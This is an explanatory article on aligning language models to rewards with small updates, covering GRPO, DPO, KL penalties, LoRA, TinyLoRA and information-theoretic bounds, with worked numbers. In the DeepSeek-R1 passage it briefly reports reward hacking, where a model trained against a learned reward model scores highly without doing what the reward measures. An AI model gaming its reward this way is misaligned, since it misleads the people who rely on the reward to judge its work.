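# Aligning large models with small updates: few trained parameters, little data and a reward signal

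## What does it mean to align a model to a reward while changing little of it?

Aligning a language model to a reward means training an existing model further so that its answers receive a higher reward, a number that stands for what people want from it, such as a correct solution, a helpful reply or a refusal to assist with something dangerous. The model already has most of its abilities from earlier training on a very large body of text. The further training, called post-training, often lets every weight in the model change. Some researchers study whether training only a small set of adjustable numbers, or using only a handful of examples, can produce the same gain, and whether the rest of the model's behaviour then stays as it was.

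"Small" has at least four meanings in this research, and an update that is small in one sense can be large in another. Telling them apart requires some background on what training changes and what it is meant to achieve.

### Weights, policies and imitation

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation that training sets. A mid-sized open model has about seven billion weights, arranged in matrices. To answer a prompt, the model draws one token according to the calculated probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a policy, which is a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. Training changes the weights, but users interact only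 with the policy, and the size of the change in the weights does not determine the size of the change in the policy.

The simplest way to change a policy is to train it to imitate examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to those answers. It minimises −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the example answer, averaged over the examples. An answer with probability 1/2 contributes 0.69 to this loss and one with probability 1/10 contributes 2.3, so the answers the model was least likely to give contribute most. The answers are fixed in advance and need not be ones the model would ever have produced itself. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats SFT as the stage that teaches the question-and-answer format on which the later,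 reward-driven stages depend.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes only a small set of parameters, which may be existing or added. Both can train a model by imitation or with a reward.

### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score, called the reward, instead of example answers. The model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. For language models, the reward has two main sources.

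One is a learned model of human preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure: people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a single number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice. The standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

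If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time, and if answer A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will prefer A 73% of the time. The reward model approximates human judgement and is reliable only on answers similar to those it was fitted to.

The other source of reward is a checking program. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines this reward as 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the checker can run the code against test cases. Such a reward is called verifiable. It needs no preference labels, but it works only for tasks where a program can check the result, which is largely why most of the evidence on small updates comes from mathematics.

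A single training pipeline can use both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic. For general helpfulness it used a reward model fitted to 66,000 preference pairs, and for safety it used another fitted to 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each preference pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised, so the pairs reflect "human preference" only loosely. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because such models are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained scores highly without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

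### The objective, and what the KL term does

With a reward r in hand, the usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over prompts x and over answers y that the policy itself produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

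KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)),

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and training moves it to 0.5 and 0.5. Taking the average under the starting model gives the forward KL:

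KL(π₀ ‖ π) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Taking the average under the new model gives the reverse KL, 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51 nats. The penalty in the objective uses the reverse KL because the answers come from the new model during training. Lambert explains that this penalty grows large when the new model puts substantial probability on answers that were unlikely under the reference model. Research on forgetting often reports the forward KL, so two papers can report different values for the same shift.

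The same two answers show how β works. Let B be correct (reward 1) and A wrong (reward 0). Moving from 90/10 to 50/50 raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4, but incurs a penalty of 0.51 · β. At β = 1 the penalty exceeds the gain. The best policy is found by multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling the results to sum to one. At β = 1 this gives B a probability of about 0.23. The 50/50 policy is best when β is about 0.46, and at β = 0.04 the best policy gives B practically every time.

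Published coefficients are small. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning, used 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. These values don't transfer exactly to the toy case, because real answers are hundreds or thousands of tokens long and implementations differ in how they combine the penalty across tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so after the first replacement the penalty no longer measured distance from the original model.

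Many training runs with verifiable rewards drop the penalty. Lambert reports that reasoning-focused code often turns it off, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools on mathematics problems, also omits it. The first reason for the penalty is weaker in these runs, because a correct checking program stays accurate however far the policy moves. Without the penalty, nothing explicit in the objective keeps the model close to where it began, so if it does stay close, something else in the training is the cause.

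### One step of GRPO, with numbers

Turning the objective into changes to the weights is the job of a policy gradient method. The core of every such method, in the form given by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, is

change in weights ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x).

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make the answer y more likely. The advantage A is how much better than average that answer was. The weights move along the gradient if A is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

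Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the average. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network for it, typically about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them all and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

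Suppose a model samples four answers to a mathematics problem, and a checking program gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size, which gives 0.58 here and advantages of ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a different policy loss for GRPO and PPO, notes that the estimate depends on this convention, the group size and how varied the rewards are.

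Suppose these four are the only answers the model can give, and each starts with a probability of 0.25. Suppose also that the step adds 0.1 to the log-score of every answer with a positive advantage and subtracts 0.1 from the log-score of every other answer.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
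| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.275 |

The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.50 to 0.55. GRPO uses clipping, a technique from PPO that limits how much the model can learn from one batch of answers. Clipping divides an answer's current probability by its probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio passes a set limit in the desired direction, the answer stops contributing to the update. With a limit of 20%, the correct answers in the table would stop contributing when their probability reached 0.30, and the wrong ones when theirs fell to 0.20, until the model sampled a fresh batch. This training counts as on-policy because the samples always come from the current model or a very recent version of it.

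The model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. But one correct answer among sixteen gets a large advantage, about +3.9, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is small in such a lopsided group. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division for this reason, but it gives less weight to hard problems that the model solves only occasionally.

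Unlike the table, a real model has no separate parameter for each answer. An answer is a long string of tokens, in basic GRPO every token in it receives the same advantage, and the weights that produce those tokens also produce the answers to every other prompt. Raising the probability of one correct solution therefore changes the probabilities of solutions that were never sampled, including solutions to problems outside the training set. The hoped-for generalisation comes from these shared weights, but they also cause unintended changes elsewhere.

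### DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) pursues the same KL-regularised objective from preference pairs, without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around, so that a policy defines its own implied reward, β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), up to a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting this into the preference formula gives a loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

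−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The updates are strongest for pairs that the implied reward ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint still applies implicitly, through the reference model π₀. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so unlike GRPO it is not on-policy. Its results usually concern preferences rather than checked correctness.

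### Four things called a small update

The engineer limits the number of trainable parameters before training starts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for instance, freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. This is done mainly to save memory and storage. Training has to store a gradient for every trainable weight, and common optimisers also store running averages. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a seven-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes, so ten specialised copies take 140, whereas ten small sets of added parameters can share one copy of the base model. Specialised versions are now routine in large-scale training. Lambert counts nine specialist models behind Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and more than ten behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Both companies distilled their specialists into a single final model.

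Changing little of a model can also mean that few of its weights end up different, which one can measure only by comparing the model before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines update sparsity as the fraction of weights that stay the same, counting two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. In public models trained with a range of reinforcement learning and preference methods (the paper groups DPO with the former), between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same by this definition, although full fine-tuning could have changed any of them. The benefit is again storage, since one could keep only the changed values and their positions. Training might also be cheaper if there were a way to know in advance which weights would change.

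A single matrix can illustrate the difference between these two senses. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. The smallest possible LoRA update has rank 1, meaning it changes the matrix along a single direction. It trains 8,192 numbers, but the product of its two thin matrices generally changes all 16.8 million entries. Changing only the diagonal affects 4,096 entries, or 0.02%, but can produce an update of the highest possible rank. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, like the diagonal update, were sparse but had more than 99% of the maximum rank on average.

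A third measure of change is the distance the weights move, usually calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving one weight by 1 covers the same distance as moving a million weights by 0.001 each. Measuring this distance requires no prompts or sampled answers, and a model whose weights have barely moved seems likely to have kept its old abilities. Several established methods for reducing forgetting keep the weights near their earlier values. But a large distance doesn't always mean that the model behaves differently. If a model applies two matrices one directly after the other, doubling every entry of one and halving every entry of the other moves both matrices a long way without changing the model's answers.

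Most people ultimately care about keeping changes in a model's behaviour small, and the standard measure of those changes is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original. Before further training, a model can already write code, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests, and whoever trains it on mathematics wants to preserve all of that, including safety training that may have been expensive. The KL divergence depends on the prompts used to measure it. A policy can stay close to the original on algebra problems but move far from it on medical questions, and KL measured only on algebra would not directly show the difference.

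How well the measures of weight change can stand in for this last measure is an empirical question. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting, meaning lower scores on tasks the model could do before. The size, sparsity and rank of the weight change did not track forgetting consistently, but the forward KL on the new task did. The link is weaker in some settings, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and the drop on other tasks. Neither result suggests that training few parameters guarantees a small change in behaviour.

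### Few prompts and few sampled answers

"Little data" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean few prompts or few answers. In SFT, each prompt usually comes with one example answer, so the two counts are about the same. In on-policy training, the model writes the answers and can write many for each prompt, so the counts can differ widely. Each training step in *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, or 512 answers. Over the 10,400 steps that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, this comes to about 5.3 million sampled answers from 1.6 passes through the questions. A run that repeated a single question for a thousand steps, with 16 answers a step, would still learn from 16,000 answers.

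Using fewer prompts saves labels. Each prompt needs a worked solution in SFT, a known final answer in training with a verifiable reward, or a set of human comparisons when fitting a reward model. A known final answer is the easiest of these to supply and can be used to score any number of attempts. Sampling fewer answers saves computation, which is now the larger expense at the leading companies. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026. A method that trains on one prompt but samples as many answers as before does little to reduce that share.

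## How few parameters can a reward be learned with, and why so few?

Even when a reward-training run samples millions of answers, the resulting changes to the model can fit in a small file. LoRA cut the number of trained parameters from billions to millions, and in February 2026 a team reported raising a seven-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics by training only 13 parameters. Updates that small barely affect some other models. This variation is relevant to how much reward training teaches a model and how much it brings out abilities the model already had.

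### LoRA and LoRA-XS

With LoRA's correction added, a weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + (α / r) · BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number chosen by the engineer, and α is a fixed scaling constant, often 32. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction starts at zero. After training, one can add the correction to W permanently or keep it as a separate file, called an adapter, for use with the original model.

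The correction has r(d + k) trainable numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, that is 131,072 at rank 16 and 8,192 at rank 1. LoRA can't go lower, because A and B have to match the width and height of W. *LoRA-XS* (2024) avoids this limit by training a small matrix between two frozen ones, both taken from the model itself.

The tool for this is singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in the matrix's input, the columns of U are directions in its output, and Σ holds a list of strengths in descending order. Multiplying by W amounts to measuring how much of the input lies along each input direction, scaling that amount by the matching strength, and adding the result to the output along the matching output direction. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest directions and trains an r × r matrix R between them:

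W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ.

R has r² numbers, however large W is. At rank 1, R is a single number that scales W's strongest direction up or down. At rank 2, it has four numbers, two of which let input along one direction affect the output along the other.

### From intrinsic dimension to rank 1

The idea that fine-tuning needs few free parameters is older than LoRA. In 2020 Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied intrinsic dimension to language models. A model's intrinsic dimension on a task is the size of the smallest random subspace of its weights in which training still gets nearly the result of full fine-tuning. They argued that it is low for well-pretrained models, and LoRA built on this in 2021. Their evidence came from supervised training, so it left open whether learning from a reward would need more or fewer parameters.

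*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), Google's PERL study, trained both the reward model and the policy with LoRA and compared them with full fine-tuning on six datasets. The tasks included summarising, giving helpful answers, giving harmless answers and operating a phone interface. On text tasks, the adapters held less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. A larger model judged the results. For the largest text model in the study, the judge rated 98.2% of the LoRA policy's answers harmless, against 96.6% under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was slightly ahead on helpfulness, with a win rate of 63.0% against 61.3%.

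These headline figures use the best rank for each task, which was 1 for harmlessness and 16 for helpfulness. At rank 1, helpfulness fell to 57.9%. Accuracy on the phone interface was 77.7% at rank 1, no better than with supervised fine-tuning alone, and 86.4% at rank 16. According to the paper's text, policies improve with rank, but according to the caption of its results table, there is no significant variation. The results are more consistent with an effect of rank that depends on the task. Model size also mattered. With the smallest model, summaries from the LoRA policy beat the baseline 31.7% of the time, compared with 48.4% under full fine-tuning.

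In September 2025, *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab with John Schulman as lead author, tested low ranks more carefully. The experiments varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate separately in each condition. The separate searches were important because LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and a poorly chosen rate can make either method look bad.

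For reinforcement learning, the team trained the base version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The team rewarded correct answers. They chose Llama because Alibaba had pretrained its Qwen models partly on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs. The team then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder collection. LoRA at every rank tested and full fine-tuning improved the model almost identically, including on AIME competition problems not used in training.

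In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind. Higher-rank adapters fell behind later. Thinking Machines Lab interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity.

The match also depends on which matrices have an adapter. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's representation separately and contains most of the weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only attention. Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters did worse than MLP-only ones, both in supervised training and in reinforcement learning on MATH. Adapter size did not explain the gap, since on Llama 3.1 8B an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million.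 Adapting attention as well as the MLP brought no further gain, so the practical advice to adapt every layer matters mostly because it includes the MLP. Sidahmed and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which may partly explain why rank 1 sometimes fell short for them.

### Does rank 1 hold up elsewhere?

Other groups have found the same match in some settings but not in all. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the original, describes a rank-1 run on SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. Over 500 steps of training on mathematics, the run's average reward followed the same curve as full fine-tuning. The curve shows reward during training and doesn't measure performance on new problems.

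In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the pseudonymous developer kalomaze compared ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64. Rank 1 was enough for sorting names alphabetically over several turns, although full fine-tuning kept a small lead. Ranks 1 and 4 learned more slowly than 16 and 64 when restoring shuffled sentences to their logical order, and the gaps were wider still on mathematics. The runs were short, and even the rank-1 curve on the sentence task was still rising after 100 steps. kalomaze also divided α by √r, whereas the original experiments divided it by r. Under the original scaling, this is equivalent to giving the rank-64 adapter an α eight times that of the rank-1 adapter, so some of the rank-64 adapter's faster learning may come from larger steps.

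In a third case, low ranks did well and high ranks failed. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems with GRPO. Ranks 1 to 32 scored between 76% and 79%, and rank 1 matched the best of them. Rank 64 scored 73%, rank 128 scored 5% and rank 256 scored 2%. Larger batches did not fix the high ranks, and the main failures recurred with a second random seed. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse, which Kazakov and Javat attribute to the combination of batch size, training length and learning-rate schedule. Extra capacity did not help in these runs, and under some settings it made training unstable.

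In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B ended below 4% on these problems with every adapter the researchers tried, regardless of rank. They did not fully fine-tune Llama, so the result does not show that the adapters were too small. A more likely reason is that Llama solved these problems too rarely to give GRPO any differences in reward to learn from.

### How TinyLoRA gets down to one number

Even LoRA-XS needs at least one parameter for each matrix it adapts. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with seven matrices each, so adapting all of them takes at least 560 parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed this minimum with TinyLoRA, which makes two changes to LoRA-XS.

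The first change replaces the trainable matrix R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Each r × r matrix P contains random numbers chosen once, before training. Training changes only the u weights v₁ to vᵤ. The main experiments used r = 2, because keeping more of the matrix's directions made the results worse.

Suppose a matrix's two strongest directions have strengths 10 and 4, u is 1, the random matrix P has rows (0.5, −1.2) and (0.3, 0.8), and training sets v to 0.1. The strength of 10 becomes 10.5, and the strength of 4 becomes 4.32. Input along the second direction now also contributes −1.2 to the first output direction, and input along the first contributes 0.12 to the second. Doubling v would double all four changes, and making it negative would reverse their signs. Training can therefore change only the size and sign of the overall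 update, because P fixes the proportions between the four changes in advance.

The second change lets several matrices share the same v. If every matrix in the model shares one number, the whole update has a single parameter, which moves all the matrices at once, each along its own preset line. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so one number per matrix gives 196 parameters, and one number per group of 16 matrices gives 13. In tests on smaller models, sharing reduced performance, and for a given number of parameters, sharing less worked better.

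### What 13 parameters achieved

Before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 76% of GSM8K problems. Morris and colleagues found that training a single parameter added about four points. Accuracy reached 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with either 120 or 10,000. These figures are averages over three random seeds at the best of seven learning rates.

Supervised fine-tuning with the same adapters reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. But the supervised runs differed from GRPO in both the training signal and the source of the answers. They imitated fixed solutions from the dataset, which differ in style from what this model writes, while GRPO trained on the model's own answers. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Testing this would show how much of the gap comes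 from the reward and how much from the source of the answers.

They also trained on harder problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average score in percent, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | One number per 16 matrices | One number per matrix | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 48.0 |
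| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | – | 43.7 (196) | 59.5 |

With one trained parameter per matrix, the 7B Instruct model achieved 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The Math model, which had more room to improve, achieved only 29% of its full fine-tuning gain, but doubling its trained parameters to 392 raised this to 70%. The scores in the first and last columns come from an earlier paper by another team, so these percentages compare runs from different laboratories.

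Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute terms, to reach 95% of their best score. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, but the largest models they tested had about eight billion weights.

The model family made as much difference as size. Llama needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen for the same performance. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 parameters and hardly improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining included problems similar to those in the benchmarks.

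A later study, *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), applied TinyLoRA to ten models, covering more model families. On the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, GRPO with up to four parameters gained at most 1.9 points. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, four parameters added 6.9 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With 256 parameters the gain was 16.9 points, and with ordinary LoRA, which trained 81 million parameters, it was 28.5. Qwen2.5-7B was the most responsive base model, and 256 parameters gave it about 59% of the gain from ordinary LoRA.

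The Instruct version of the same model gained only 2.9 points on MATH-500 even with ordinary LoRA, because earlier reinforcement learning had left little to improve under these test conditions. TinyLoRA's impressive results come from Instruct models and depend on the starting score, which Morris and colleagues report as both 76% and 88.2% on GSM8K.

All of this evidence is from mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tried TinyLoRA on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a teacher, a four-billion-weight Qwen model with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, using checked answers as the reward, and then trained a TinyLoRA student to imitate it. The student kept between 84% and 97% of the teacher's accuracy across the four fields. A very small update can therefore hold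 most of what reward training achieved in those fields, although the original learning used a much larger adapter.

### The information argument

Thinking Machines Lab had expected rank 1 to be enough because a reward supplies so little information. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of the example answer is a target. A language model's loss is typically around one bit per token, so a worked solution of 150 tokens provides roughly 150 bits. In a policy gradient method such as GRPO, the model writes the answer itself, and the reward indicates only whether that answer is right.

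In symbols, the update from one answer is G = A · S, where S is the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) and A is the advantage. Let R be the unknown reward function. S depends on the current weights and the sampled answer, and once these are given it contains nothing about R. Anything the update reveals about R must therefore come through A:

I(G; R) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂(number of values A can take).

The mutual information I(G; R) is how much seeing G reduces the uncertainty about R. The entropy H(A) is the average information in the advantage, which is about one bit per answer with a right-or-wrong reward. The MATH runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so they supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about three million parameters. Earlier research had estimated that networks can store two bits per parameter, which would let the adapter store about six million bits,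 far more than the runs supplied.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that the bound applies only to policy gradient methods that give one reward per answer, and that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more. The bound is also only a maximum, and a model that never earns a reward learns nothing.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested the argument in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens drawn from a set of 2,048. Each sequence contains exactly 704 bits and no pattern, so an adapter can only get better at predicting it by storing information about it. LoRA adapters held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, which supports the assumed figure of two. Full fine-tuning of the same small model stored 3.95. Placement mattered here too. With about the same number of parameters, MLP adapters stored 3.06 bits per parameter and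 attention adapters stored 2.03. The largest model in these tests had 1.5 billion weights.

They then trained the same adapter on three-digit addition, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. Both raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. To estimate how much information specific to its 2,000 training examples each adapter had stored, the researchers compared how well it predicted those answers with how well it predicted answers to new sums. The adapter stored about 193 bits with supervised fine-tuning and about 57 with GRPO. The GRPO run sampled 48,000 answers, so the adapter kept a tiny fraction of the information the rewards could have supplied. Neither figure includes the general skill of adding, which also helps on new sums.

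A further experiment showed where the one-bit account works and where it fails. The training set contained random codes that the model could not work out from the question. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. GRPO sampled 1,536 answers for a code that appeared 64 times, and at most ten were correct. The model therefore learns very little from the reward about answers it rarely gives. But when it gives an answer often, repetition can imprint far more than one bit of its text, because each rewarded sample moves the weights towards the full text. The bound applies to information about the reward function, not to how strongly training reinforces what the model already tends to write.

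### What 208 bits can and cannot contain

The rank-1 LoRA adapter could store more information than the rewards could provide, but TinyLoRA's adapter is too small to store all the information its rewards could provide. Training on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, four answers to each and three passes through the data, which gives at most 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 bits of reward. Thirteen parameters in bf16, a 16-bit number format, hold only 208 bits.

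The figure of 90,000 bits is an overestimate, because a mostly predictable result carries less than one bit. When a model is right 76% of the time, each result carries 0.80 bits on average, and at 91% it carries 0.44. The total is still roughly 40,000 to 70,000 bits, hundreds of times more than the adapter can hold. Spare capacity therefore can't explain why 13 parameters work. Most of the rewards must have been redundant, with thousands of them pointing to the same small adjustment.

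The small number of trained parameters also limits how much the training can have taught the model. Once the random matrices are in place, 208 bits can select one of at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model. That is as much information as 26 characters of plain text hold, too little to write down even one of the word problems with its solution. The model must therefore already have had the arithmetic, the ability to read a problem and the habit of working in steps, or have needed only a slight change in its strongest directions to gain them.

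Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for the task may already be in the weights, so that only the style of answering has to change. For example, the model may learn to write longer solutions, which helps on mathematics and may need few parameters. In their training runs, adapters with more parameters tended to earn higher rewards and write longer answers, which is consistent with this idea but does not separate the effect of length from that of other changes. The differences between model families also fit the explanation. If the update selects an ability that is already present, it should fail where the ability is weak or where moving the weights along the preset lines does not reach it, and very small updates did little for the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models.

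A small description can be useful in its own right, because it limits overfitting. An update of C bits can select from about 2ᶜ candidates, and with enough training prompts it becomes unlikely that any of them scores well by luck. Zhu and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. With high probability, accuracy on new problems of the same kind falls below training accuracy by no more than about

√(C · ln 2 / 2m),

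where m is the number of training prompts, if one samples enough answers to each. For 208 bits and 7,500 prompts, the full formula allows a drop of about 10 points. Their own guarantees came within 6 to 11 points of the measured accuracy and lay 9 to 51 points above the untrained model. Their students were larger than the 13-parameter adapter. Although they describe the adapter as having 16 coefficients, the size of the penalty they report implies an update of several thousand bits, which would fit 16 coefficients for each matrix. The guarantee also says nothing about problems of a different kind, or about anything the reward does not measure.

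### What the 26 bytes leave out

The 208 bits, or 26 bytes, count only what training selected once everything else was in place. Using the update also requires the base model, with its billions of weights, and the directions U and V that SVD extracts from it. In principle, anyone with the base model can recompute these directions, but different hardware can produce slightly different ones, and the 13 numbers are meaningless without the exact originals. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore store the directions with every adapter they export, which adds 16,384 numbers for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at r = 2. The recipient also needs the random seed to regenerate the same random matrices, and has to know which matrices share a parameter.

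The researchers chose the learning rate, r = 2 and a sharing scheme by comparing alternatives. Picking the best of seven learning rates adds at most 2.8 bits to the description, but it may affect the reported score more than that suggests, because the best of several noisy results tends to overstate a method's performance. None of these choices changes the order of magnitude of the description's size. But the 26 bytes don't measure how much work it took to find the update or how much the update changes the model. The GSM8K run still sampled up to 90,000 answers from a model with seven billion weights, and its 13 numbers altered 196 matrices.

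### Finding the numbers without gradients

With so few parameters, one can search for good values by trying them. Kulkarni and colleagues did this in October 2026 with LlMBO, which calculates no gradients. It is based on Bayesian optimisation, a standard technique for problems with few variables where each test takes a lot of time or computation. LlMBO tests a candidate set of parameter values by running the model on 256 training problems and recording the share it gets right. It then uses a statistical model to estimate the score and its uncertainty at untested values, and chooses the next candidate from these estimates. The search concentrates on a region around the best values so far, which widens after successes and narrows after failures.

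With one, two or four parameters, this search did at least as well as GRPO on the same adapters. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it gained 5.8, 7.1 and 10.3 points on MATH-500, against 4.8, 2.2 and 6.9 for GRPO. On the three base models from other families, where TinyLoRA helped little, the two methods performed about equally. The search's advantage faded at eight parameters, and at 64 and 256 it did worse than GRPO on average and gave erratic results.

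The search can also optimise the model's score when it always picks its most probable token, which GRPO can't do directly. Averaged over four model families, it then passed GRPO's final score after about 2,000 sampled answers, while a typical GRPO run sampled 101,000. The gains were small (2.6 points on GSM8K against 1.1 for GRPO), and GRPO had been training for a different way of choosing tokens. Still, 2,000 right-or-wrong results, which contain at most 2,000 bits, were enough to find a better setting. This supports the view that most rewards in a long run repeat information from earlier ones, at least when there are only a few numbers to set.

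### Do richer rewards need more parameters?

If rank 1 is enough because a right-or-wrong reward carries so little information, a reward that scores every step or token should need a larger adapter. Gernitis tested this in a 2026 Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. The project compared three rewards for mathematics problems: one for a correct final answer; one for each reasoning step, based on a model's assessment of whether the step looks promising; and one for each token, based on the probability a larger teacher model assigns it. For each reward, Gernitis trained LoRA at five ranks from 1 to 256 and also trained all the weights, with three random seeds.

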